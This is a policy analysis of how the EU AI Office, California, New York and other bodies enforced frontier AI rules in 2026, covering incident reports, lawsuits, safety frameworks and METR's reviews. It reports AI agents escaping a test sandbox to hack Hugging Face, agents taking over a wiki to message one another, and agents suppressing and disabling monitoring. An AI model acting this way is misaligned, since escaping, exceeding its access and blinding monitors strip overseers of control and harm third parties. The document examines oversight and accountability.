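Evaluation requires much more expertise, and one of the later powers depends on it. *Article 93* of the Act lets the European Commission request measures to reduce a systemic risk only where an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". An office that could not test models well would therefore struggle to demand a new safeguard, however clear its legal authority. The Commission can request a model's withdrawal without meeting that condition, but this is a drastic step to take without evidence. A developer can also offer commitments, which the Commission can then make binding.

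The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission ask for any access that the developer's own employees have when it evaluates a model. This includes access to the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how the model behaves. The Commission may also tell the developer to switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators did, which makes it harder for the developer to learn the tests and prepare for the next round.

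The same regulation addresses the conflict of interest that spoiled Gujarat's audits. Before appointing an outside expert, the Commission must consider any contracts the expert has had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. This protects independence, but it could also shrink the already small pool of experienced evaluators, since many of them have worked for developers.

The European Commission can fine developers for more than unsafe models. Its published text of Article 101 sets the same maximum fine for a developer that ignores a request, gives a misleading answer or refuses access to a model. Christoph gave a lower maximum of 1% of turnover for refusing information or access, but the official text doesn't include one. Before fining a developer, the Commission must send it the preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The EU's Court of Justice can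 cancel, reduce or increase any fine.

If a model poses an urgent risk of serious damage and its developer appears to have broken the act, the Commission can also order interim measures before it opens a formal case, and can keep the model off the market. The rules for this procedure entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

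### A year of persuasion

Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap*, reported that during its year without enforcement powers the Commission would rely on alerts from the scientific panel, which the AI Office could follow up from August 2025. But the Commission appointed the panel only on 1 June 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), so there was no panel to send alerts for the first ten of the twelve months.

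The office relied on talking to developers instead. Wilson Sonsini says that for a year the office helped companies implement the rules, received information from them and held "technical compliance dialogues". Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, found the office's approach very cooperative.

It is hard to tell what these dialogues achieved, because neither the Commission nor the developers seem to have named a safeguard that changed as a result. The dialogues did spare some companies formal questions later. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the first requests did not go to every provider because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with some. The AI Office still describes dialogue as its preferred first step, even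 though it now has formal powers.

The most visible event of the first year was the signing of the Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show that they meet their duties. Signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign any of it, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the act.

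The signatures are weak evidence that an unenforced law changes behaviour. Several signatories already had safety frameworks, so signing may have committed them to little that was new. They also knew exactly when enforcement would begin. Christoph notes that the Commission had promised signatories more trust and warned others to expect more requests and more detailed ones. A company could therefore sign in 2025 partly for easier treatment in 2026. Websites similarly cut their use of outside suppliers when Europe's data protection law took effect, before any large fine. Meta's refusal had no legal consequences for a year, because the office could not yet send formal requests.

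The duty to publish a summary of training data is a better test, because anyone can see whether a summary exists. In September 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reported that the Commission was seeking more transparency from providers that had not published one. Unless all the missing summaries were for older models, some companies had ignored a simple, binding duty for up to a year. If they publish now, enforcement will be the most likely explanation, since the duty has not changed.

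### Questions for more than 30 companies

The AI Office's first formal requests, dated 24 August 2026, were titled "Simple request for information", but Mätzler did not consider them simple. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported that they went to more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia. The Commission did not name the recipients. If the code still had 24 signatories then, at least seven recipients had not signed it.

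According to Soares, the requests focused on how developers secure their models, whether they allow independent testing, and how they monitor models after release. Companies also had to answer questions about copyright and how they train their models. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about the duties that apply only to them.

AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes the requests as a preliminary step before a possible formal investigation. Even at this stage, a company can be fined for giving a misleading answer about its outside testing, whereas it faced no fine under the AI Act for exaggerating that testing in a blog post. Its answer also gives the office a specific claim to check later.

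The office had about 35 people working on enforcement, roughly one for each set of replies it had to check. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute called the requests for missing training-data summaries a necessary first step, but said information requests "on their own are not enough".

### Which incidents reached the AI Office?

Incident reports should offer another comparison, since the duty to report applied both before and after the Act became enforceable. Several incidents from 2026 have become public, and the AI Office learned of them in different ways.

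| Incident | When | What the AI Office received |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI agents flooded RubyGems, a public software library, with packages | May 2026 | No report |
| A breach of an Australian government health portal | June 2026 | Unknown, because OpenAI has not said |
| OpenAI agents took over a disused German wiki | Spring 2026 | A report, on an undisclosed date |
| OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face | July 2026 | Word from OpenAI before the public knew |
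| Anthropic models entered three organisations' systems | Disclosed in July 2026 | Word from Anthropic before the public knew |

The entry for Hugging Face appears to contradict Brando Benifei's complaint, reported by 高, that the EU learned of the incident from a company blog post. On 31 July, Commission officials told reporters that both companies had informed them privately before going public (Foo, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). Both accounts could be true, since Benifei sits in the European Parliament and the companies spoke to the Commission.

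The officials did not say how much notice they had received. The act requires a report "without undue delay". A phone call the evening before a blog post would fit the officials' account but might still be too late. Both companies also made contact before the Commission could fine anyone, so its enforcement powers cannot have forced them to do so, although the companies knew that those powers were only days or weeks away.

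OpenAI did not report the RubyGems incident, and it is unclear whether the act required it to. Soares says the act required a report. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* is less certain, because legislators wrote the definition of a serious incident for finished AI systems and never adapted it to the underlying models. The definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Lawyers usually take "property" in this context to mean physical objects, so a hack that damages only data might not count.

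The Commission has tried to close this gap with guidelines that treat serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, and the Code of Practice does the same, but neither binds a court. OpenAI may therefore have read the duty narrowly in good faith, or it may have preferred not to report while there was no penalty for staying silent. LawAI suggests encouraging reports by telling developers that the office will treat those who report everything as acting in good faith. The code already provides that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

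The German wiki incident raises the different question of when OpenAI reported it. OpenAI's agents had occupied the site for two months and used it to pass messages to one another, leaving about 18,000 posts. Outside researchers discovered this, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that OpenAI's leadership had known for weeks before the company said anything publicly.

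A Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report but would not say when. The date would help show why OpenAI filed. The legal duty may well have prompted the report if OpenAI filed soon after its leadership found out about the incident, but if it filed only after the researchers exposed the incident, publicity is at least as good an explanation.

Even with the date, it might be hard to tell whether the report was late. The Code of Practice allows five days to report a cybersecurity breach and 15 days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Nobody has shown that the agents stole anything or caused measurable harm, so it is unclear which deadline applied, if either did.

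Regnier said that incident reports are "not just a tick-box" and must be precise about the measures a company plans to take, which suggests that officials are reading them closely. But a reporting duty cannot help the AI Office with an incident the developer has not noticed, and in this case neither OpenAI's monitoring nor the office found the problem first.

### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

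The AI Office's questions about the July incidents are the clearest sign so far of what its new powers add. OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily. The office judged these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarised in Constantin (2026), *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The companies could now be fined for refusing to answer or for answering misleadingly.

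The office wanted more detail about the breaches and whether they had affected any organisation based in the EU. Both companies replied. They had cooperated before and might have provided some of that information anyway, but the formal requests set a deadline and made it riskier to leave something out. It is not public whether the replies added anything important to the earlier documents.

The office also sought outside advice. On 9 October it convened its scientific panel for a special meeting on incidents in which developers had lost control of models, as the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* records.

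Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could begin that month or slip to January (cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A spokesperson said that the Commission had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the replies. As of 6 December, it had not opened formal proceedings against either company.

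Google disclosed on 18 September that one of its Gemini models had also entered the systems of three companies during a test, but the reported investigations concern only OpenAI and Anthropic. The office may be choosing its first cases carefully, or it may not have turned to Google yet.

So far, the only changes that can reasonably be traced to enforcement are in what developers tell the Commission. No public evidence shows that a developer has delayed a release or strengthened a safeguard because of the AI Office's powers. Four months is a short time to see either effect, and companies rarely explain such decisions in full.

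### Does the act cover a model still in testing?

The biggest obstacle to punishing anyone for the July incidents may be that they happened during tests. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the act regulates models placed on the EU market and excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach it. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was an internal one that OpenAI says it never intended to release.

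The Commission interprets its reach broadly, and told Soares that the duties to assess and reduce systemic risk apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", beginning with its main training run. *Article 55* gives this view some support, because it covers risks that "may stem from the development" of a model as well as from its sale or use. It would be odd to require developers to manage the risks of development but ignore everything that happens before release.

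Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there is no clear consensus. Gori describes the act as product legislation, built around the moment a company puts something on the market. On that view, the duties in Article 55 apply to providers of models that have reached the market and don't cover purely experimental models.

The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) offers a partial way around this by also counting a model as on the market if its developer builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. The exception for purely internal uses does not cover models with systemic risk. This helps the Commission more when a developer's staff already rely on an unreleased model in their daily work than when the model has only been run in tests.

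LawAI makes another argument from the facts of the Hugging Face case. The incident also involved a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on 9 July while the incident was under way. Since the act covers incidents to which a model contributes indirectly, LawAI argues that Sol's involvement made the incident reportable, and that a proper report then had to describe the internal model too. The argument depends partly on a released model happening to be involved, and the next incident might involve only unreleased ones.

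| Status of the model | How far the act reaches |
| --- | --- |
| On the EU market | The duties apply |
| In testing before a planned EU release | The Commission applies the duties from training onwards; some lawyers agree but think enforcement must wait for the release |
| Internal, but involved in an incident with a released model | LawAI thinks the developer must report the incident |
| Internal, and acting alone | Least certain |

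More engineers could establish exactly what a model did during a test without settling whether the developer had broken the law. The Commission can publish clearer guidelines to tell developers what it expects, but only a court ruling or an amendment to the act would bind everyone.

Choosing a remedy is also difficult. The Commission can order a developer to withdraw a model from the market, but that has little effect if the model was never on the market. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, pointed out to Soares that a company can also say it has shut one model down and moved on to another. Pandit suggests checking instead whether OpenAI and Anthropic have kept their promises under the Code of Practice, which include reassessing risks after a serious incident and adding safeguards when a risk becomes unacceptable. Those promises concern a company's conduct over time,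 so they would remain relevant after it retired the model.

According to Bloomberg's sources, the Commission might treat the July incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Legal experts doubted in October that the act covers this. The companies could also object that the breaches took place before 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to fine them, although their duties already applied. That objection would not apply to a misleading reply to one of the autumn's requests, because the reply would have come after that date.

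### How long did the Digital Services Act take?

The lack of fines after four months is unsurprising. The Digital Services Act is the closest benchmark because the Commission also enforces it directly against large technology companies. Its main duties for the largest platforms began in August 2023, and Christoph notes that the Commission fined no one during the first year. It issued its first fine, €120 million against the social network X, in December 2025.

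| Step | Digital Services Act | AI Act, general-purpose models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Duties begin | August 2023 | August 2025 |
| Commission can enforce them | August 2023 | August 2026 |
| First formal proceedings | December 2023 | None by 6 December 2026 |
| First fine | December 2025 | None by 6 December 2026 |

Under the Digital Services Act, the first fine came about 27 months after the first duties began. At the same pace, the AI Act's first fine would come in late 2027 if counted from August 2025, when its duties for AI models began, or in late 2028 if counted from August 2026, when the Commission could start enforcing them. The later date is the fairer comparison because the Commission could enforce the Digital Services Act from the day the platforms' duties began. One earlier case is weak evidence for a forecast, but it suggests that a fine in the first few months would have been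 exceptional.

The AI Office looks better when first proceedings are compared. The Commission opened its case against X about four months after the platforms' duties began. If it opens cases against OpenAI or Anthropic in December or January, it will have done so four or five months after its powers began, with a smaller and less experienced team.

Christoph argues that the early platform investigations changed companies' behaviour well before any fine, because platforms that had regarded compliance as a formality saw that the Commission was serious. This is plausible and fits the finding that investors responded to a country's first insider-trading prosecution. But Christoph gives no example of a platform that changed a particular practice for this reason.

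The fine against X concerned features that outsiders could inspect fairly easily, such as its paid verification badges and its advertising archive. Proving that a developer badly assessed the risks of an unreleased model would be much harder. The AI Office's first fine may therefore be for something easier to prove, such as a missing training-data summary or a misleading answer to a request for information.

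## How have US states enforced rules on frontier developers?

Since January 2026, SB 53 has allowed California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, to sue large developers over missing or misleading safety documents. The EU's AI Office could not issue fines until seven months later. In November 2026, Bonta sued OpenAI over its models' attack on Hugging Face, but the lawsuit's caption cites much older laws, not SB 53.

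SB 53 mostly obliges developers to write documents and keep to them. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets these duties for large developers:

| What the developer must produce | Who sees it | When |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A safety framework | The public | Reviewed every year; any material change published with reasons within 30 days |
| A transparency report on each new model | The public | By the day of release |
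| A summary of catastrophic risks from using its own models internally | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses |
| A report of any critical safety incident | The same office | Within 15 days of discovery |

If an incident could soon kill or seriously injure someone, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage. To count as catastrophic, the risk must also involve a model that helps with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

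The act also protects employees whose job is to manage the risk of safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the Attorney General about a serious danger or a breach of the act. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to their dismissal, the developer must produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Legislators removed contractors from this protection late in the process, according to a California Legislature analysis. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

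California's SB 53 provides no inspectors and does not require developers to submit models for testing. The state's Office of Emergency Services must review the incident reports that developers send through its online portal, but it depends on developers to send them.

The act does not settle how to count violations. Suppose a developer sells a model for 60 days without a safeguard it promised in its framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million if a court treats the release as one violation and $60 million if it counts each day separately.

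Developers also have much freedom in what they publish. A California Assembly committee noted that the bill, SB 53, set no specific standards for the disclosures, so a developer only has to explain whether and how it handles catastrophic risks. The developer can include its transparency report in a system card, the long safety document that leading companies were already publishing with their models. When OpenAI released a coding model in February 2026, it published a system card and relied on its existing safety framework, much as it had before. That release led to the first public accusation that a developer had violated SB 53.

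### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that GPT-5.3-Codex was the company's first model to reach "high" cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. For models at that level, the framework called for safeguards against misbehavior by the model, such as deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it could do. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards. Such a failure would previously have been only a broken promise, but since January, California's SB 53 has allowed fines for large developers that fail to follow their own frameworks.

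OpenAI said it had complied with the law. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous, but said the framework required the extra safeguards only when a model combined high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It had explained this reading in the system card it published with the model. OpenAI said it had concluded from tests and its own experts' judgement that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked such autonomy.

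Critics disputed both parts of this defence. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the relevant documents and did not find them ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. It also argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had topped benchmarks for completing tasks alone. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and was using substitute tests while it developed better ones.

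The Midas Project's point about timing is reasonable. SB 53 lets a developer change its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. OpenAI could therefore have added the autonomy condition to its framework with little legal difficulty. Explaining a narrower reading in one model's system card is not obviously equivalent to amending the framework.

SB 53 would excuse OpenAI for false statements about compliance made in good faith, but not for failing to follow its framework. To prove that failure, the state would have to show what the framework required and, if OpenAI's reading was right, how autonomous the model was. Bonta's lawyers could argue about the wording themselves, but they would probably need outside experts to judge the autonomy tests. SB 53 gives them no right to run their own tests on the company's premises.

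A representative of the Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. No public penalty or lawsuit over the release seems to have followed. The office may have investigated the allegation and found nothing, or it may never have investigated. Prosecutors have good reasons to keep investigations quiet, but as a result other developers learned nothing about what happens to a developer that departs from its framework. The American paper mills, by contrast, cleaned up because they could see that a neighbour had been fined.

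Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the possible violation embarrassing because SB 53 lets a company choose its own safety plan and change it as needed, and requires only that the company follow the plan and not lie about it. The fine also gives a company a reason to promise less next time, because a framework that says "we will consider further safeguards" is much harder to break than one that names them.

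### An attack that SB 53 did not clearly cover

The Hugging Face attack in July was much more serious than the Codex release, but OpenAI probably had no duty to report it under SB 53. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the law covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* cites a Politico report that also placed the attack outside the law's disclosure rules.

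The text leaves slightly more room for argument. Three of its four categories of critical safety incident do require actual harm. The remaining one covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, even if nobody is hurt. It has two conditions:

- The deception must happen outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior".
- It must demonstrate a materially greater catastrophic risk.

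It is debatable whether the exclusion applies, because OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking but, as KQED notes, nobody told the models to leave their closed environment. The models got out mainly by exploiting a software flaw, which is not clearly deception, and the state would also have to show that the escape demonstrated a greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI would have a reasonable defence on either point.

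A later disclosure fits the category better because it involved agents doing real work rather than being tested. In October, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI may have reported this to the state in confidence, but the public may never know, because CalMatters notes that the state's annual summaries will not identify the models involved.

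The gap came from the law's wording. According to the legislature's analysis, a late amendment narrowed some categories of incident to those that actually cause harm. More inspectors at the Office of Emergency Services could not have enforced a reporting duty that legislators had removed.

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to close the gap by requiring developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, such as a model breaking through another organisation's security to reach confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development. The company had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier. Its request came in the last days of the legislative session, when it was unclear whether lawmakers had time to act.

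Darren Kimura, whose company sells AI control systems, offered a less flattering explanation for OpenAI's request. Kimura argued that costly monitoring rules could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, but also thought the rules might be necessary (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). OpenAI had made a similar argument about small companies when it was resisting regulation. The objection would be weaker if lawmakers limited the new duties to developers above SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold.

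### California sues under older laws

California Attorney General Bonta was able to sue without an amendment. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November 2026, cites two general laws. The unfair competition law prohibits unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices of any kind, and public nuisance law covers conduct that endangers the community at large. The complaint's opening pages set out the case without mentioning SB 53. SB 53 left this route open by stating that its duties add to those under other laws and do not limit existing remedies.

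Bonta accuses OpenAI of deceiving the public and endangering it. OpenAI had assured people that it tested dangerous models under strict control and constant oversight. The state alleges that OpenAI instead removed safeguards from models it knew to be unpredictable and tested them in a flawed environment. It also alleges that, in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later.

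These general laws suited the case better than SB 53. Bonta does not have to show that the attack meets the definition of a critical safety incident, and he can seek much larger remedies. SB 53 provides only a fine when a developer breaks its own framework or fails to report an incident, whereas Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. For a company of OpenAI's size, a court order about how it tests models could matter far more than a $1 million penalty.

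But a general law doesn't tell a developer beforehand how much monitoring is enough. A judge will have to decide that afterwards, probably with experts disagreeing about what was foreseeable. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the lawsuit appears to single out one company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. If a court agrees that the risk is common to the industry, OpenAI might look less careless, or the danger to the public might look greater.

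### What the state could not find out

Bonta's office had plenty of legal skill. The complaint lists eight other lawyers under his name, and the office filed it about four months after the attack. Three weeks after that filing, the EU's AI Office, which has a specialised law and technical staff, had not opened formal proceedings. However, the state had trouble getting the facts it needed to prove its case.

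According to the complaint, OpenAI answered the Attorney General's subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", its own blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen communications with outsiders. These described selected incidents only in general terms. The state says OpenAI refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) treats this alleged obstruction as a central part of the case.

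Pusateri disputes that OpenAI has been uncooperative. He said the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office to share information and would continue to do so. He also pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published since the attack, its stronger safeguards, and a new framework for identifying agents that depart from their instructions. No court has yet ruled on whether OpenAI's answers to the subpoenas were adequate.

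In the investigation, OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Some of those episodes may have been trivial and others as serious as the Hugging Face attack, but the state says it cannot tell which. Mission Local reports that members of Congress also demanded key records from OpenAI "to little avail".

California already had the legal power to demand documents, so another statute granting the same power would add little. The state had no independent knowledge of what had happened inside OpenAI. An investigator who has never seen a developer's testing systems has to ask for "all records of incidents", and the company decides what that covers. An investigator who knew those systems could ask for the network logs from a particular week, and would notice if a day was missing. Regular inspections would give the state that knowledge,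 but SB 53 does not provide inspectors.

The lawsuit may now get the state the documents it did not get through subpoenas, because a judge can order OpenAI to hand them over and penalise it for refusing. That will take time, and the state's lawyers will still need technical help to understand the documents.

A group of campaigners faces the same shortage of inside information. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) began a suit by four organisations against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The organisations could not have sued for penalties under SB 53, because only the Attorney General can bring such cases. They rely on news reports for their account of the year's incidents, and much of their evidence about danger comes from the chief executives' public statements.

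### Other attorneys general

States without a frontier AI law have also used general laws. On 3 August 2026, the attorneys general of 15 states with no equivalent of SB 53 told OpenAI in a letter that it might have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). They told the company to preserve 11 categories of records, protect whistleblowers and stop the kind of hacking test that had led to the attack. They also warned that a court could punish it for losing evidence, but the letter was not itself a court order.

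Later that month, OpenAI paused some internal work on a model called Astra, paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, and kept its largest planned run of that training on hold. OpenAI said it paused the work on Astra because the model had reached a critical level of cybersecurity risk and needed stronger security controls. The letter may have added pressure, but the attack had already given OpenAI strong reasons to stop. California's lawsuit came about three months later, so it cannot explain these pauses.

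Other cases concern ChatGPT's effects on its users. Florida sued OpenAI and Altman in June over allegedly deceptive practices, according to Faegre Drinker (2026), and at least eight states have sued over harm to children and dangerous medical advice. In these cases, state lawyers can interview the people who were hurt and read their conversations with the chatbot, but when an internal model fails a test, the developer holds almost all the evidence.

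### New York's oversight office

New York is trying to create a permanent oversight body. Its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that amendments signed in March 2026 brought most of the act's duties into line with California's. The main remaining differences concern oversight.

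| | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Power to write detailed rules | Very limited | Broad |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first, $3 million for later ones |
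| Who pays for oversight | The state | Large developers, in proportion |

BillTrack50 lists the New York penalties as maximums, so three violations could cost a developer up to $7 million there, compared with $3 million in California. Even $7 million is a small sum for a leading AI company. Davis Polk adds that New York's Attorney General, in addition to the new office, can enforce some of the duties.

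The office's funding may matter more than the fines, because large developers must cover its running costs. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (Public.Law) bars large developers from developing or operating a frontier model in New York unless they pay their share and file a current disclosure statement. The statement must contain "all the information required by the office". The required information is mostly names, addresses and owners, but the wording might let officials ask harder questions without a new statute.

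The office will also have more say over how often large developers summarise internal risks. Both states expect a summary every three months, but a Californian developer can choose another reasonable schedule by telling the state in writing, whereas a New York developer needs the office's agreement. The office's parent department has regulated cybersecurity for almost a decade, which should help the office's staff recognise evasive answers. DWT's account of the act does not include any duty to submit models for testing.

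New York also copied California's definition of a critical safety incident. If agents escaped from a test in 2027 and broke into another company without injuring anyone, OpenAI's lawyers could probably make the same arguments in New York as in California, and the 72-hour period might never begin. The new office could issue rules explaining how it interprets the definition, but it cannot change the statute.

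*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the state's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, signed in July 2026, as the first state law to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor will check whether the developer complies with the act. Because the developer hires the auditor, the value of the audits will depend largely on whether auditors can risk displeasing their clients, which Gujarat's auditors could not. The law takes effect in January 2027, but the audit requirement does not begin until January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins.

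## Do developers keep safety promises, and does outside review help?

Until the Illinois audits begin, American developers largely decide for themselves whether to give a private reviewer access and what safety promises to make beyond their duties under state law.

The first large set of promises dates from July 2023, when seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Their promises included having outsiders attack their models to find faults, protecting model weights from theft, and reporting publicly what their models could and could not do, but the White House set up no way to check whether they kept them.

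*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored each of the 16 companies on all of them. A company earned a point only if material it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had kept that part of the promise.

The 16 companies scored an average of 53% on the eight commitments. OpenAI scored highest with 83% and Apple lowest with 13%, though Apple had signed less than six months before the cut-off. On six of the commitments, at least one company got full marks. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero. Some signatories develop few models of their own, so that commitment hardly suited them.

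The method cannot distinguish a broken promise from one that a company kept without publishing evidence. A company with excellent security for its model weights would score zero if it published nothing about it, and one with mediocre security could score full marks by publishing a detailed blog post. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and note that companies may have good security reasons not to publish. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. The 17% is therefore better evidence that outsiders could confirm little than that companies protected their models badly.

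A high score doesn't show that the pledge changed what a company did. The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and they may have done much of the same work without a White House pledge. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies should report, six months after making a pledge, what they did to meet it and whether they would have done it anyway.

### Promises to stop

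The Seoul commitments of May 2024 were more demanding. Signatories agreed to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, that stated which risks would be intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those limits. But each company set its own limits, and again nobody was assigned to check compliance.

Anthropic has since dropped a unilateral commitment to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about risk. It made the change in the third version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Nathan Calvin of Encode included this in a list of complaints about the company. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) sets out the list and the reply from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Calvin also objected that Anthropic had written a second, weaker document, its "frontier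 compliance framework", with no binding provisions on models used inside the company.

Amodei defended both changes as necessary for flexibility. This defense has some merit, since a developer that stops alone may hand the lead to a less careful rival. But a promise to stop matters only when stopping would hurt the company, which is also when the company will most want flexibility. The second document may reflect the incentive that SB 53 gives companies to promise less. If California can enforce only the weaker document, Anthropic risks less by breaking the stronger one.

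Companies also miss their own standards without deciding to. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had taken eleven months to notice a gap in its classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous requests. A security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic retroactively gave itself a worse rating for chemical and biological risks as a result. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) lists other lapses from the same disclosure. Unrestricted, unmonitored AI agents had access to sensitive resources. Anthropic also exposed models' written reasoning to grading during training, which can teach a model to write reasoning that looks good instead of reasoning that reveals what it is doing.

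These examples all come from Anthropic because it published a 186-page account of its own risks, so a developer that published nothing would have looked better.

A wider comparison requires asking several developers the same questions. The non-profit evaluator METR piloted this with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). It examined the risk that AI agents working inside these companies could escape control, which is closer to testing safety than scoring published frameworks would be. But all four companies had agreed to take part, so the pilot provides no evidence about developers that would have refused.

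### What METR saw at Anthropic

Since 2025, METR has reviewed reports that Anthropic writes about its own models. For the first review, METR (2025) received an unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by AI models and a draft of Anthropic's internal critique of that report, and interviewed key employees. The later reviews are the best public evidence of what a private reviewer can add.

The October 2026 review concerned misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its case on eight claims. Some are about what the models can do, such as the claim that they are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Others are about the models' aims, or about whether monitoring and other barriers would limit any damage.

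METR's Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* solely on the internal version of Anthropic's report, and called the review relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July 2026, as Anthropic had concluded. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

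METR's reasons for agreeing matter as much as its agreement. If a model is safe because its safeguards work, a stronger model may be safe too, provided the safeguards keep up. But a model that is safe because it isn't capable enough to do great harm offers no reassurance about the more capable models Anthropic is trying to build.

METR became more worried about Anthropic's monitoring after seeing examples that the company had left out of the public report. Jurkovic and colleagues thought these examples showed that the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even an expert who read the public report carefully would therefore have trusted the monitoring too much without access to the withheld examples.

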